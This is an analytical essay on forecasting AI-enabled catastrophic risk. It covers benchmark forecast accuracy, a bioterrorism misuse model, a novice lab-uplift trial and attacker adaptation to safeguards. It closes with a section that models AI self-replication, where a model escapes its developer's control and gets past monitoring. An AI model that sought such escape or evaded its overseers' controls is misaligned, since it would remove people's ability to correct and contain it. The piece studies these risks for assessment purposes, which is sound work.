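Assessors cannot use a trend line to predict when models will gain a capability that none has had so far. They can instead use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people with relevant knowledge. Enough questions about AI progress now have known outcomes to show how far such forecasts can be trusted.

### A virology result that arrived early

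*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records of forecasting geopolitical and other events. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change in each of 13 scenarios where AI models gained some capability.

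Five teams of virologists had taken the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments with viruses. In one scenario, a model matched the best team by early 2026. The median expert put the yearly risk of the epidemic at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if this happened. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants expected a model to match the best team only after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that developed the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025, months after the survey. Models had probably also fulfilled a second scenario, in which they perform strongly on long questions about creating biological threats.

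The panel's forecast of the test result was therefore wrong by more than five years. The 1.5 percent figure is a forecast of what would follow from that result, and nobody can yet say whether it is right. An assessor who trusted the panel in early 2025 would have used 0.3 percent, which gets a 6 for an epidemic of this size in the matrix from Wisakanto and colleagues. After the test result, the panel's answers imply 1.5 percent, which gets a 7.

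The two percentages also imply that an early result seemed unlikely. For someone who held both median views, 0.3 percent would be a weighted average of the 1.5 percent risk if a model matched the virologists by early 2026 and some lower risk if none did. Even if the lower risk were zero, this person could have given the early result at most a 0.3/1.5 = 20 percent chance.

Forecasters probably did not raise their estimates to 1.5 percent. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after the o3 result was public (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median estimate for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3 percent, even though the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The respondents were not the same 68 people surveyed earlier, and some may not have known about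 the result or thought it important. Still, a developer that had planned its safeguards around a jump to 1.5 percent would have found little sign of one in the later survey.

Conditional forecasts can also be mistaken for causal ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains the difference with an example from politics. If a bad economy helps the opposition win an election, a forecaster may correctly expect more economic trouble after an opposition victory, even if the new government causes none of it. Similarly, an expert told in advance that a model would match virologists by 2026 might infer that AI was advancing quickly in general. Part of the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent could reflect those other advances.

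### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule grades a forecast against the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected grade by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score, which is proper, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30 percent chance that a company will raise its own rating for biological risk this year. If the forecaster reports *q*, the expected Brier score is

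0.3 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.7 × *q*²

The expected score is 0.21 for an honest report of 30 percent, 0.25 for a report of 50 percent and 0.30 for a report of zero. Without the squaring, the rule would not be proper. The expected score would be 0.42 for an honest report and 0.30 for a report of zero, so the forecaster would do best by calling the event impossible.

Small probabilities are hard to grade even with a proper scoring rule. Suppose one forecaster gives an epidemic a 1 in 1,000 chance this year and another gives it 1 in 100. If no epidemic happens, their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.0001, where lower is better. The first forecaster scores slightly better, but very probably would have done so even if the true chance had been 1 in 100. Someone who said zero would have scored better than both. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, only about one in a thousand such questions would penalise the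 person who said zero.

The same problem affects the 0.3 and 1.5 percent estimates. If the true yearly risk is 1.5 percent, there is an even chance that 46 years will pass without an epidemic of that size. Ten years without one would favour the lower estimate by only 1.13 to 1 (0.997¹⁰/0.985¹⁰), while one epidemic would favour the higher estimate by 5 to 1.

Forecasts of larger catastrophes are even harder to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population by 2030 at 0.08 percent if AI progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid. At most one of those conditions will come true, so at least one of the forecasts can never be scored. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, the other will score well even if it was a poor estimate of the risk.

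AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the risk of extinction in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved and their views on long-term risks. These participants' forecasting records on nearer events therefore give an assessor little basis for choosing among their risk estimates.

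### Forecasts and outcomes

The best record of AI capability forecasts is for benchmarks. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that typically pays professional forecasters according to a proper scoring rule. The contest covered four benchmarks, including MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level). *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results.

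Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a later survey of 421 people, most with some experience in AI. They predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025 and whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The newest results come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panel members predicted the length of software task that a model would complete 80 percent of the time.

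In the table, the forecasts are group medians or group averages, and the miss for a yes-or-no question is a Brier score.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 (2021 contest) | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
| MMLU score, June 2022 (2021 contest) | 57.1% | About 68% | 11 points too low |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 (2022 tournament) | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Happened | 0.84 and 0.95 |
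| Models match the top virology team (biorisk study) | After 2030 | By April 2025 | More than 5 years too late |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics, end of 2025 (survey) | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs, end of 2025 (survey) | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| OSWorld, simple computer use, end of 2025 (survey) | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks, end of 2025 (survey) | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
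| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear rating to "high" in 2025 (survey) | 30% | Happened | 0.49 |
| Longest task at 80% success, end of 2026 (panel, spring 2026) | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | Nearly reached with seven months left |

The 50.3 percent result on MATH came out on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7 percent, so the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high if the question had closed a day earlier. The forecasters' more serious mistake was to treat such a jump as almost impossible. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group he chose for its track record and interest in AI, to forecast MATH scores for 2026. The 2022 result was already near the 75th percentile of that forecast.

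Forecasters in the tournament also set too narrow a range of possible outcomes. At first the superforecasters were 95 percent sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be no higher than 55 percent. Steinhardt (2023) reported in *AI forecasting two years in* that a model had reached 69.6 percent by mid-2023.

The 2025 survey was much more accurate. Two of its five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, including the one for RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems (the forecast was 1.1 and the score was 1.13). The participants had the advantage of a short horizon, and many had already seen the first o3 scores. They did worst on the questions closest to misuse: their largest benchmark error was on cybersecurity, and they also underestimated the chance of a higher biological-risk rating. Based on the participants' comments, Epoch AI attributes the cybersecurity error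 to some of them ignoring the existing trend and others expecting developers to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

The rating question also shows how hard it is to resolve forecasts of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI first treated a system as "High" in 2025 as a precaution, so a forecaster who doubted that models had the capability but expected the company to be careful should have given a high probability. Epoch AI believes that a later model, GPT-5.2, did meet the standard for helping novices.

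### Do the errors run one way?

The 2021 contest, the tournament and the 2025 survey together included twelve forecasts of benchmark scores on fixed dates. Ten of the scores were higher than forecast, two of them only slightly. The exceptions were SWE-bench Verified and a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over the previous 18 months. In August 2025, Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32 percent for the end of 2026, higher than most of the institute's panel expected. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054.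 OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters were still giving AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one in 2026 as late as that summer.

Todd attributes his own errors partly to averaging an old, slower trend with a newer, faster one, and partly to expecting scores to rise in equal steps. If a score doubles every six months, it goes from 2 to 32 percent in two years. Someone who sees it rise from 2 to 4 percent and then adds two points every six months would predict only 10 percent.

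However, the record overstates the bias for questions that ask when something will happen. By December 2026, a forecast of 2031 can already have proved too late, but it cannot yet have proved too early. The early results for two of the biorisk study's 13 scenarios are therefore weak evidence about the other 11. Forecasts for fixed dates avoid this problem. They were also mostly too low, but their errors are not independent, because one unexpectedly good training method can raise scores on many benchmarks at once.

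Forecasters have also overestimated technological progress. In the tournament, they expected too much progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The median superforecaster predicted that capture plants would remove 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the plants removed 0.01 million. People also overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues used in their survey. Todd finds that leaders of AI companies were mostly somewhat too optimistic, and that events moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of faster-than-usual progress.

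These cases suggest that forecasters underestimate results on tests done entirely on a computer and overestimate results that depend on factories or laboratories. The pathogen hazard involves both, so a wider range of dates, with a substantial chance of arrival within the next year or two, fits the record better than simply moving every forecast date forward by a few years.

### Superforecasters, specialists and AI models

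AI experts forecast AI benchmark results better than superforecasters did. Across three benchmarks and the mathematics Olympiad, AI experts in the tournament gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, compared with 9.7 percent for superforecasters. Steinhardt also ranked the experts higher after the contest's second year. His ranking was provisional because the tournament had asked about 2024, so he had to judge its forecasts against newer predictions.

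Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions in the tournament, so specialists do not have a general advantage. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on AI, carbon capture and hydrogen, which made them less accurate on carbon capture and hydrogen. Superforecasters were also closer than virologists on the laboratory trial. By spring 2026, the superforecasters on the institute's panel expected faster AI progress than the experts did. They expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

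Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the groups did. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat a simple extrapolation of the trend. A median also cannot remove an error that most of the group shares, so the choice of participants matters. The 2025 survey recruited mainly through its organisers' posts on X and their AI newsletter, and half its participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Such a group might forecast well while AI progress is fast and badly if it slows down.

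Steinhardt thinks effort and incentives matter too. In 2022 he judged experts mainly by informal conversations, in which they seemed to underestimate progress even more than the contest's forecasters. Experts' formal forecasts, made for small prizes, turned out better, and he became more hopeful that experts could forecast accurately with some training.

AI models can now make forecasts themselves. Alexander reports that specialised systems equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but that they underestimate AI progress too. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six general models on scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach from four options 79 percent of the time. But it did no better than chance at predicting whether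 an advance would happen, and the dates it predicted were 9.5 months too late on average. Some of that lateness comes from the choice of questions, since every advance in the test had happened by March 2026. The models did worst at yes-or-no judgements, which an assessor needs when asking about an unprecedented capability.

### What a benchmark forecast leaves out

Even with a perfect forecast of the virology score, an assessor could not have predicted when the dangerous capability would arrive. The test measures whether a model can explain how to fix a failed experiment. An attacker would also have to carry out the advice, and designing a new pathogen requires more than troubleshooting known methods.

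AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that the scores indicate a real danger, because widely available models can help anyone working with viruses solve practical problems. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls the link between benchmark performance and real-world risk an open question. This caution carries weight because SecureBio helped show that o3 had matched the virologists.

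The biorisk study gives a further reason for caution, because its experts seem to have reacted to the general idea of dangerous AI more than to the particular ability described. They also considered a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. This seems a much more direct route to an epidemic than a high score on written questions, yet the median risk estimate was 1.25 percent, slightly lower than the 1.5 percent for the virology test. Both figures are medians from a small group, so the order may be due to chance, but several other scenarios also produced increases of similar size.

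The experts expected safeguards to reduce the risk substantially. In the influenza scenario, their median estimate fell from 1.25 to 0.4 percent if developers protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and the law required DNA and RNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase over the 0.3 percent baseline. This forecast is as hard to score as the others about epidemics.

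An assessor can separate the part of an estimate that will be scored from the part that won't. Suppose a panel gives a 60 percent chance that a model will pass a pathogen-related test within three years, and a 20 percent chance that a model that passes has the dangerous capability. Ignoring models that have the capability but fail the test, the chance that the capability emerges in that time is 12 percent. After three years, the panel can check the first forecast against whether a model passed. The 20 percent figure needs different evidence, such as trials in which people use the model for laboratory work. A good record of forecasting benchmark results would do little to support that figure.

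## Can misuse be estimated once the capability exists?

Even if a model can help people make a dangerous virus, an epidemic requires someone who wants to cause one, manages the laboratory work and avoids being caught. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for GovAI, estimates each of these steps for individuals and groups of up to five who make an existing virus and cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. It excludes states and larger groups. A newly designed pathogen would be harder to make, but an assessor would have to ask the same questions about the people involved.

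### Counting possible attackers

Righetti starts with the number of people in the world who could afford the equipment, in three groups: people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. The next figures are the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would overcome practical obstacles and avoid the police, and the share who would try in a given year. These are the central values without AI help:

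| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Of those, would not be stopped | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People able to do both | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| Would try, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Yearly chance of a release | 0.59% | 0.16% | 0.03% |

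The last row adds up to about 0.8 percent. Righetti gives a release a 20 percent chance of causing an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.15 percent. The published figure is the same, although it comes from a simulation that draws each input from a range. (The report's summary tables round some inputs differently and label the third row as the share who are caught, but the detailed tables show that it is the share who succeed.)

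In the main AI scenario, a trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make such a virus within three months by 10 percentage points. AI also helps them write a satisfactory attack plan. Righetti assumes that PhDs and others benefit too, and that science graduates and others become twice as likely to try.

| | People able to do both, before and after | Share of expected releases, before and after |
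|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 19,500 → 39,000 | 76% → 21% |
| Science graduates | 52,000 → 572,000 | 20% → 61% |
| Others | 26,000 → 520,000 | 3% → 18% |

The yearly chance of an epidemic rises to about 1.1 percent by this arithmetic and 1.0 percent in the published simulation. The main source of risk changes from a small number of specialists to people who could not have succeeded without help.

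Almost half of the increase depends on the assumption that more people would try. If AI made people more capable but no more willing to try, the same calculation would give about 0.7 percent instead of 1.1 percent. The assumption is plausible, but a laboratory trial cannot test it.

Righetti estimates that such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average. The estimate of yearly deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 in the main scenario, and to 52,000 if AI or other tools also help people find more dangerous viruses.

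### Which numbers carry the uncertainty

Righetti's 90 percent range for the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.02 to 1.4 percent without AI help and 0.15 to 13 percent with it. Each range overlaps three bands of the likelihood scale that Wisakanto and colleagues propose.

The rate at which people try contributes most to the uncertainty. Righetti's range for biology PhDs is 0.03 to 3 per million a year, a factor of 100. The estimates of how many PhDs there are and how many could make the virus each span a factor of 10. If these inputs are independent and roughly lognormal (symmetrical on a scale of powers of ten), the chance of a release by someone in this group is uncertain by a factor of about 300. Knowing exactly how many PhDs could make the virus would reduce this factor to about 190, while knowing the exact rate of attempts would reduce it to about 30. The estimated number of deaths also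 spans a factor of 100, but it affects the severity of an epidemic and not its likelihood.

Smaller choices also affect the estimates. In the text, Righetti raises the share of novices who would not be stopped to 50 percent, because anyone who can make the virus is probably unusually capable. The table uses 26 percent, the value that reproduces the published totals. Using 50 percent would raise the estimate with AI help to about 2 percent and leave the estimate without it at about 0.2 percent.

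The headline figures are also medians of very skewed distributions. An assessor who needs one probability should use the mean, which is higher because a few of the simulated cases are much worse than the rest. If the distributions are close to lognormal, the means are about 0.35 percent without AI help and 2.6 percent with it. A developer that entered the medians in a risk matrix would therefore understate Righetti's view of the risk.

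Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and gave their own figures. Their median estimate was 0.1 percent without AI help and 0.6 percent with it. This agreement is weaker evidence because the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning first. Even so, some gave ranges that did not overlap.

### A trial with 153 novices

The share of people who could do the laboratory work is the easiest input to test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to have access to leading language models and the internet, and the other half to have the internet alone. The models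 ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial is more informative about large effects. A standard 95 percent interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the language-model group. This excludes the 10-point gain in Righetti's scenario, even though that scenario concerns a harder task. Language models in mid-2025 therefore probably did not help novices that much within eight weeks.

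The language models may have helped somewhat. People with language models did better than people without them on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

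The trial could overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to combine the tasks into one project, so the results do not show that anyone could have made a virus from start to finish. But they worked only four hours a day and stopped after eight weeks. Righetti estimates that without AI, 63 percent of the successes among science graduates would come from people willing to spend at least a year. Only about 8 percent of those who tried for a month would persist that long. AI could therefore make the largest difference by helping people succeed before they lose interest, and an eight-week trial covers only the beginning of that period.

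### Written tests and newer models

Language models help novices much more with written and coding tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices did such tasks in biology, and those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, according to a comparison of uplift studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). An assessor who put a fourfold improvement into Righetti's calculation would have overstated the laboratory result.

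Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for this gap. Benchmark questions come from experts, who know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, while a novice may not be able to do either. The participants may also have used the language models poorly; 40 percent of those with access to them never uploaded an image for analysis. But people who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

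Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models also frequently gave incorrect advice. In their comparison, a 2026 model gave correct advice where a mid-2025 model had not. This makes the trial less reassuring. Better models might not help novices much if they failed only because they lacked practical skill, but if bad advice was part of the reason, newer models have already removed some of the obstacle.

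Repeating the trial with newer models would show how much this matters, but the more recent evidence is thin. The *Threshold Exceedance Framework* comparison includes laboratory trials with only 8 and 10 participants. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a trial in which novices used either Reflection's own model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to plan the reconstruction of a virus, but did no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but it also reported a small sample and a significant outlier, so the trial is weak evidence either way. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

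### What forecasters expected, and how they reacted

Before the Active Site results came out, Parry and colleagues asked the 77 people in their survey to predict them.

| Group | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success, with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists know the work best, but their estimates were furthest from the result. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but there were only 17 of them, so the difference between groups could partly be chance.

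Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The change was small given that the result surprised most of them, but it is reasonable if they thought most of the risk came from people who were not novices or from laboratory accidents, which the question also covered.

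The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25 percent of people with language models succeeded, compared with 5 percent of those without. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7 percent, about twice the original 0.3 percent. Righetti's scenario has a smaller gain in laboratory success but a sevenfold increase in risk, partly because it also includes help with planning and a greater willingness to try. The estimates also differ because the forecasters included laboratory accidents, which would remain about as likely however much AI helped novices. If accidents made up half of the original 0.3 percent, for instance, a rise to 0.7 percent would mean that the risk of a deliberate outbreak had almost quadrupled.

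The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. After learning the 2025 results, they predicted that 7 percent of people with language models would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11 percent in a 2030 trial. These predictions would be easy to check with a repeat trial, which would be worth its cost because forecasters have far underestimated AI progress on written tests.

### How many people would try

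Biological attacks have been rare and have killed few people. Righetti cites a review that counted nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019, five of them from the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. Nobody has deliberately caused an epidemic like the one in Righetti's scenario.

This record could mean that hardly anyone wants to cause an epidemic, or that those who do lack the ability. The best evidence for the second explanation is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction and tried several times to produce biological weapons. After those attempts failed, it turned to the nerve agent sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people. The cult had the intent and the money, and better technical advice might have helped it succeed. However, it was far too large to count as a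 lone attacker in Righetti's estimate, and it is an unusual case. One researcher looked for groups since 1970 that might have used an epidemic virus if they had been able to, and found one strong candidate, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones.

Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person, perhaps because an epidemic would also kill their own supporters. People acting alone may care less about this.

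Righetti uses comparisons to estimate how many individuals would try. One database records 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 of individuals seeking biological agents other than toxins. About half of those whose education is known had a degree. The relevant group contains about 21 million people, so this works out to 0.01 attempts per million people per year.

Another comparison is with the 32 plots to kill US presidents since the Second World War. The report's main text puts the rate at about 0.1 per million a year, but its appendix puts it at one in 400 million, or 0.0025 per million. The appendix is right, since an adult population averaging 175 million over nearly 80 years amounts to about 14 billion person-years. Righetti's figure for science graduates, 0.03 per million, is between the two comparison rates given in the main text, but above both once the error is corrected. Lowering Righetti's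 figure to 0.01, and still doubling it in the AI scenario, would reduce the estimate with AI help from 1.1 to about 0.7 percent.

The estimate might also be too low, because public records miss attempts that people abandoned or that the police kept quiet. About eight cases involving the poison ricin have become public in the United States this century, roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that the true number was more than ten a year.

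Righetti's inputs imply 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, each involving at least a month of work. This total comes from multiplying the number of people in each group by the rate at which they try, then adding the results. It is roughly six times the number in the database, which has about 0.4 a year. That is not excessive if the public record is as incomplete for viruses as those specialists think it is for ricin. But the database covers people who sought any biological agent, and few of them wanted to start an epidemic.

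Surveys don't settle whether misuse can be estimated. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk study, the typical answer implied that about one in 100,000 biology PhDs would spend a month trying to make an epidemic weapon in 2026. Righetti calculates that this rate would imply a nearly 4 percent yearly chance of an epidemic caused by PhDs alone, more than ten times the panel's estimate of the total risk. He suspects that some participants misread the question.

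AI companies can see what people ask their models, but a request rarely reveals why someone made it. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked some research whose purpose it could not establish. Suppose that one in a million people who ask a model about biology is planning an attack, and that a filter stops every attacker but also one in 1,000 legitimate users. For each attacker it stops, it will also stop about 1,000 innocent people. The number of blocked users would then be almost useless for estimating the number of attackers, unless investigators could find out who the users were and what they intended.

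### Attackers choose

Unlike a mechanical part, an attacker who meets a new defence may look for a way around it. Suppose that would-be attackers have a 10 percent chance of success with a company's AI model and an 8 percent chance with a weaker one that anyone can download. If 70 percent of them use the company's model and the rest use the downloadable one, their average chance of success is 9.4 percent. The company then adds filters that halve the chance of success with its model. An assessor who assumes that attackers will not switch models expects the average to fall to 5.9 percent. If they all switch to the downloadable model, it falls only to 8 percent.

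The US National Research Council raised this problem in 2008, when it reviewed a bioterrorism risk assessment by the Department of Homeland Security. The assessment used a diagram of successive events, like the ones used for nuclear reactors, and experts gave probabilities for the attackers' decisions as well as for technical failures. The council's committee wanted the department to treat attackers as intelligent opponents who observe defences and pursue their own goals, and to work out their choices as part of the analysis instead of entering them as fixed probabilities.

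Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox, whose criticism of risk matrices appeared earlier, argued in a 2011 article that even perfectly calibrated experts can mislead defenders, because attackers act on different information. For example, experts might correctly conclude from what they know that a building has a 1 percent chance of being attacked, when an attacker who has found an unlocked entrance may be certain to choose it. Brown and Cox recommended defences that would work reasonably well whatever attackers knew, which is the same idea as robust decision making.

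Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the use of probabilities in a 2010 article about the department's method and its critics. They thought no single method was likely to be enough for terrorism. Modelling attackers as rational opponents is also difficult, because the analyst must specify what they want, what they know and how well they reason. A probability can still express a defender's uncertainty about an attacker's choice, as long as the analyst re-estimates it whenever the defences change. In the example above, the assessor's mistake was to keep the 70 percent estimate after the company added its filters.

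Adaptation can also make defences more effective than a fixed estimate suggests. If every route to a biological weapon becomes difficult, some attackers will give up or use guns or explosives, which are deadly but cannot start an epidemic. Aum Shinrikyo made a similar change when it switched to sarin.

Righetti assumes that more people will try when success becomes more likely, which accounts for one form of adaptation. But in the main scenario, the share who get past practical obstacles stays the same, and the calculation leaves out attackers who switch between AI models. It is therefore better for estimating the risk under a given set of defences than for comparing safeguards that attackers could avoid.

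### How earlier terrorism forecasts turned out

Experts have estimated the probability of mass-casualty terrorism before. In 2005 US Senator Richard Lugar surveyed specialists in weapons proliferation and national security, and in 2006 Matthew Bunn of Harvard published a mathematical model of nuclear terrorism. The political scientist John Mueller took the opposite view, listing 20 obstacles that terrorists would have to overcome to explode a nuclear bomb. A US commission on weapons of mass destruction issued a warning in December 2008.

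| Forecast | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey: an attack with a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapon within 5 years | 50% | Depends on the definition |
| Lugar survey: a nuclear attack within 10 years | 29% | Did not happen |
| Bunn: nuclear terrorism within 10 years | 29% | Did not happen |
| Mueller: success of a terrorist effort to explode a nuclear bomb | Less than 1 in a million | No known success |
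| 2008 commission: a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013, unless the world acted urgently | More than 50% | No mass-casualty attack of the kind it feared |

The first forecast is hard to score because insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs carrying chlorine in 2007. These were chemical attacks, but not the catastrophe most people imagine when they hear of weapons of mass destruction. The commission's warning is also hard to score, because the commission could say that governments did act, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

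The nuclear forecasts are clearer but still do not settle the argument between Bunn and Mueller. If Bunn's estimate of 29 percent per decade were right, there would be about a 50 percent chance of seeing no attack in 20 years (0.71²). Two decades without an attack therefore favour Mueller's near-zero estimate over Bunn's by only about two to one. Mueller reached his figure by giving terrorists an even chance of overcoming each of the 20 obstacles, so the multiple-stage fallacy may have made it too low.

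Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would score on tests, while these terrorism experts may have overestimated the risk of attacks, since they gave high probabilities to attacks that did not happen. An assessor who multiplies a capability forecast by a misuse forecast may therefore be combining an underestimate with an overestimate, and has no reason to think that the errors cancel out. The evidence of error is much weaker for the terrorism forecasts, because they cover overlapping years and were tested largely against the same few events, which did not happen.

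Counting attempts would test an estimate like Righetti's much sooner than waiting for an epidemic. Righetti's inputs imply about 26 attempts in ten years without AI help. If security agencies could detect half of them, they should find about 13, and finding only two would be strong evidence that Righetti had overestimated how many people try. The agencies would need to know roughly what share of attempts they miss, and outside researchers would need access to the results. Righetti expects public research to reduce uncertainty about intent less than about the other inputs, and thinks agencies with private information may have better options.

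## When no human misuser is needed: autonomous replication

A model that copied itself onto other computers, paid for them and kept running could do harm without any attacker. To estimate this risk, an assessor would need to judge how likely the model is to try this, whether it would have the opportunity, and how likely it is that nobody would stop it, rather than how likely people are to misuse the capability once it exists. Counting people who want to cause harm, as Righetti did for bioterrorism, would therefore not help.

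Propensity here means how often a model that has the chance to copy itself out of its developer's control tries to do so without being asked. An opportunity might be a coding job with internet access and a route to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. If there are *n* opportunities in a year, *p* is the propensity at each one, and *u* is the chance that nobody stops an attempt, then

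P(escape | capability) = 1 − (1 − *p* × *u*)^*n*

P(harm) = P(capability) × P(escape | capability) × P(harm | escape)

Suppose a capable model has a million opportunities to escape in a year, has a one in 10 million chance of trying at each, and gets past its developer's controls in a tenth of its attempts. The chance of at least one escape that year is about 1 percent. Human misuse is limited by how few people want to cause an epidemic, but a popular model may run millions of times a day, so even a tiny propensity to escape can matter.

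The formula treats opportunities as independent, but copies of one model share the same training, so a situation that leads one copy to try to escape would probably lead many others to try too. For the same average rate, this clustering makes it less likely that at least one copy escapes, but more likely that several escape at once.

A person could also launch a self-copying system on purpose. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) treats this as a separate threat and warns that even people with few resources may soon be able to do it. The misuse formula applies to this route, but the chance that the capability exists is higher than for an escape, because a person can supply what the model cannot get for itself, such as a downloaded copy of the weights, a server or a bank account. In an invented example, there is a 10 percent chance that a model can replicate alone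 and a 40 percent chance that one can replicate with such help. If a model that can replicate alone has a 1 percent chance of escaping, and one that needs help has a 3 percent chance of being launched by someone who provides it, escapes contribute 0.1 percent and deliberate launches 1.2 percent, so an assessor who considered only escapes would miss most of the risk.

### Weights, money and computers

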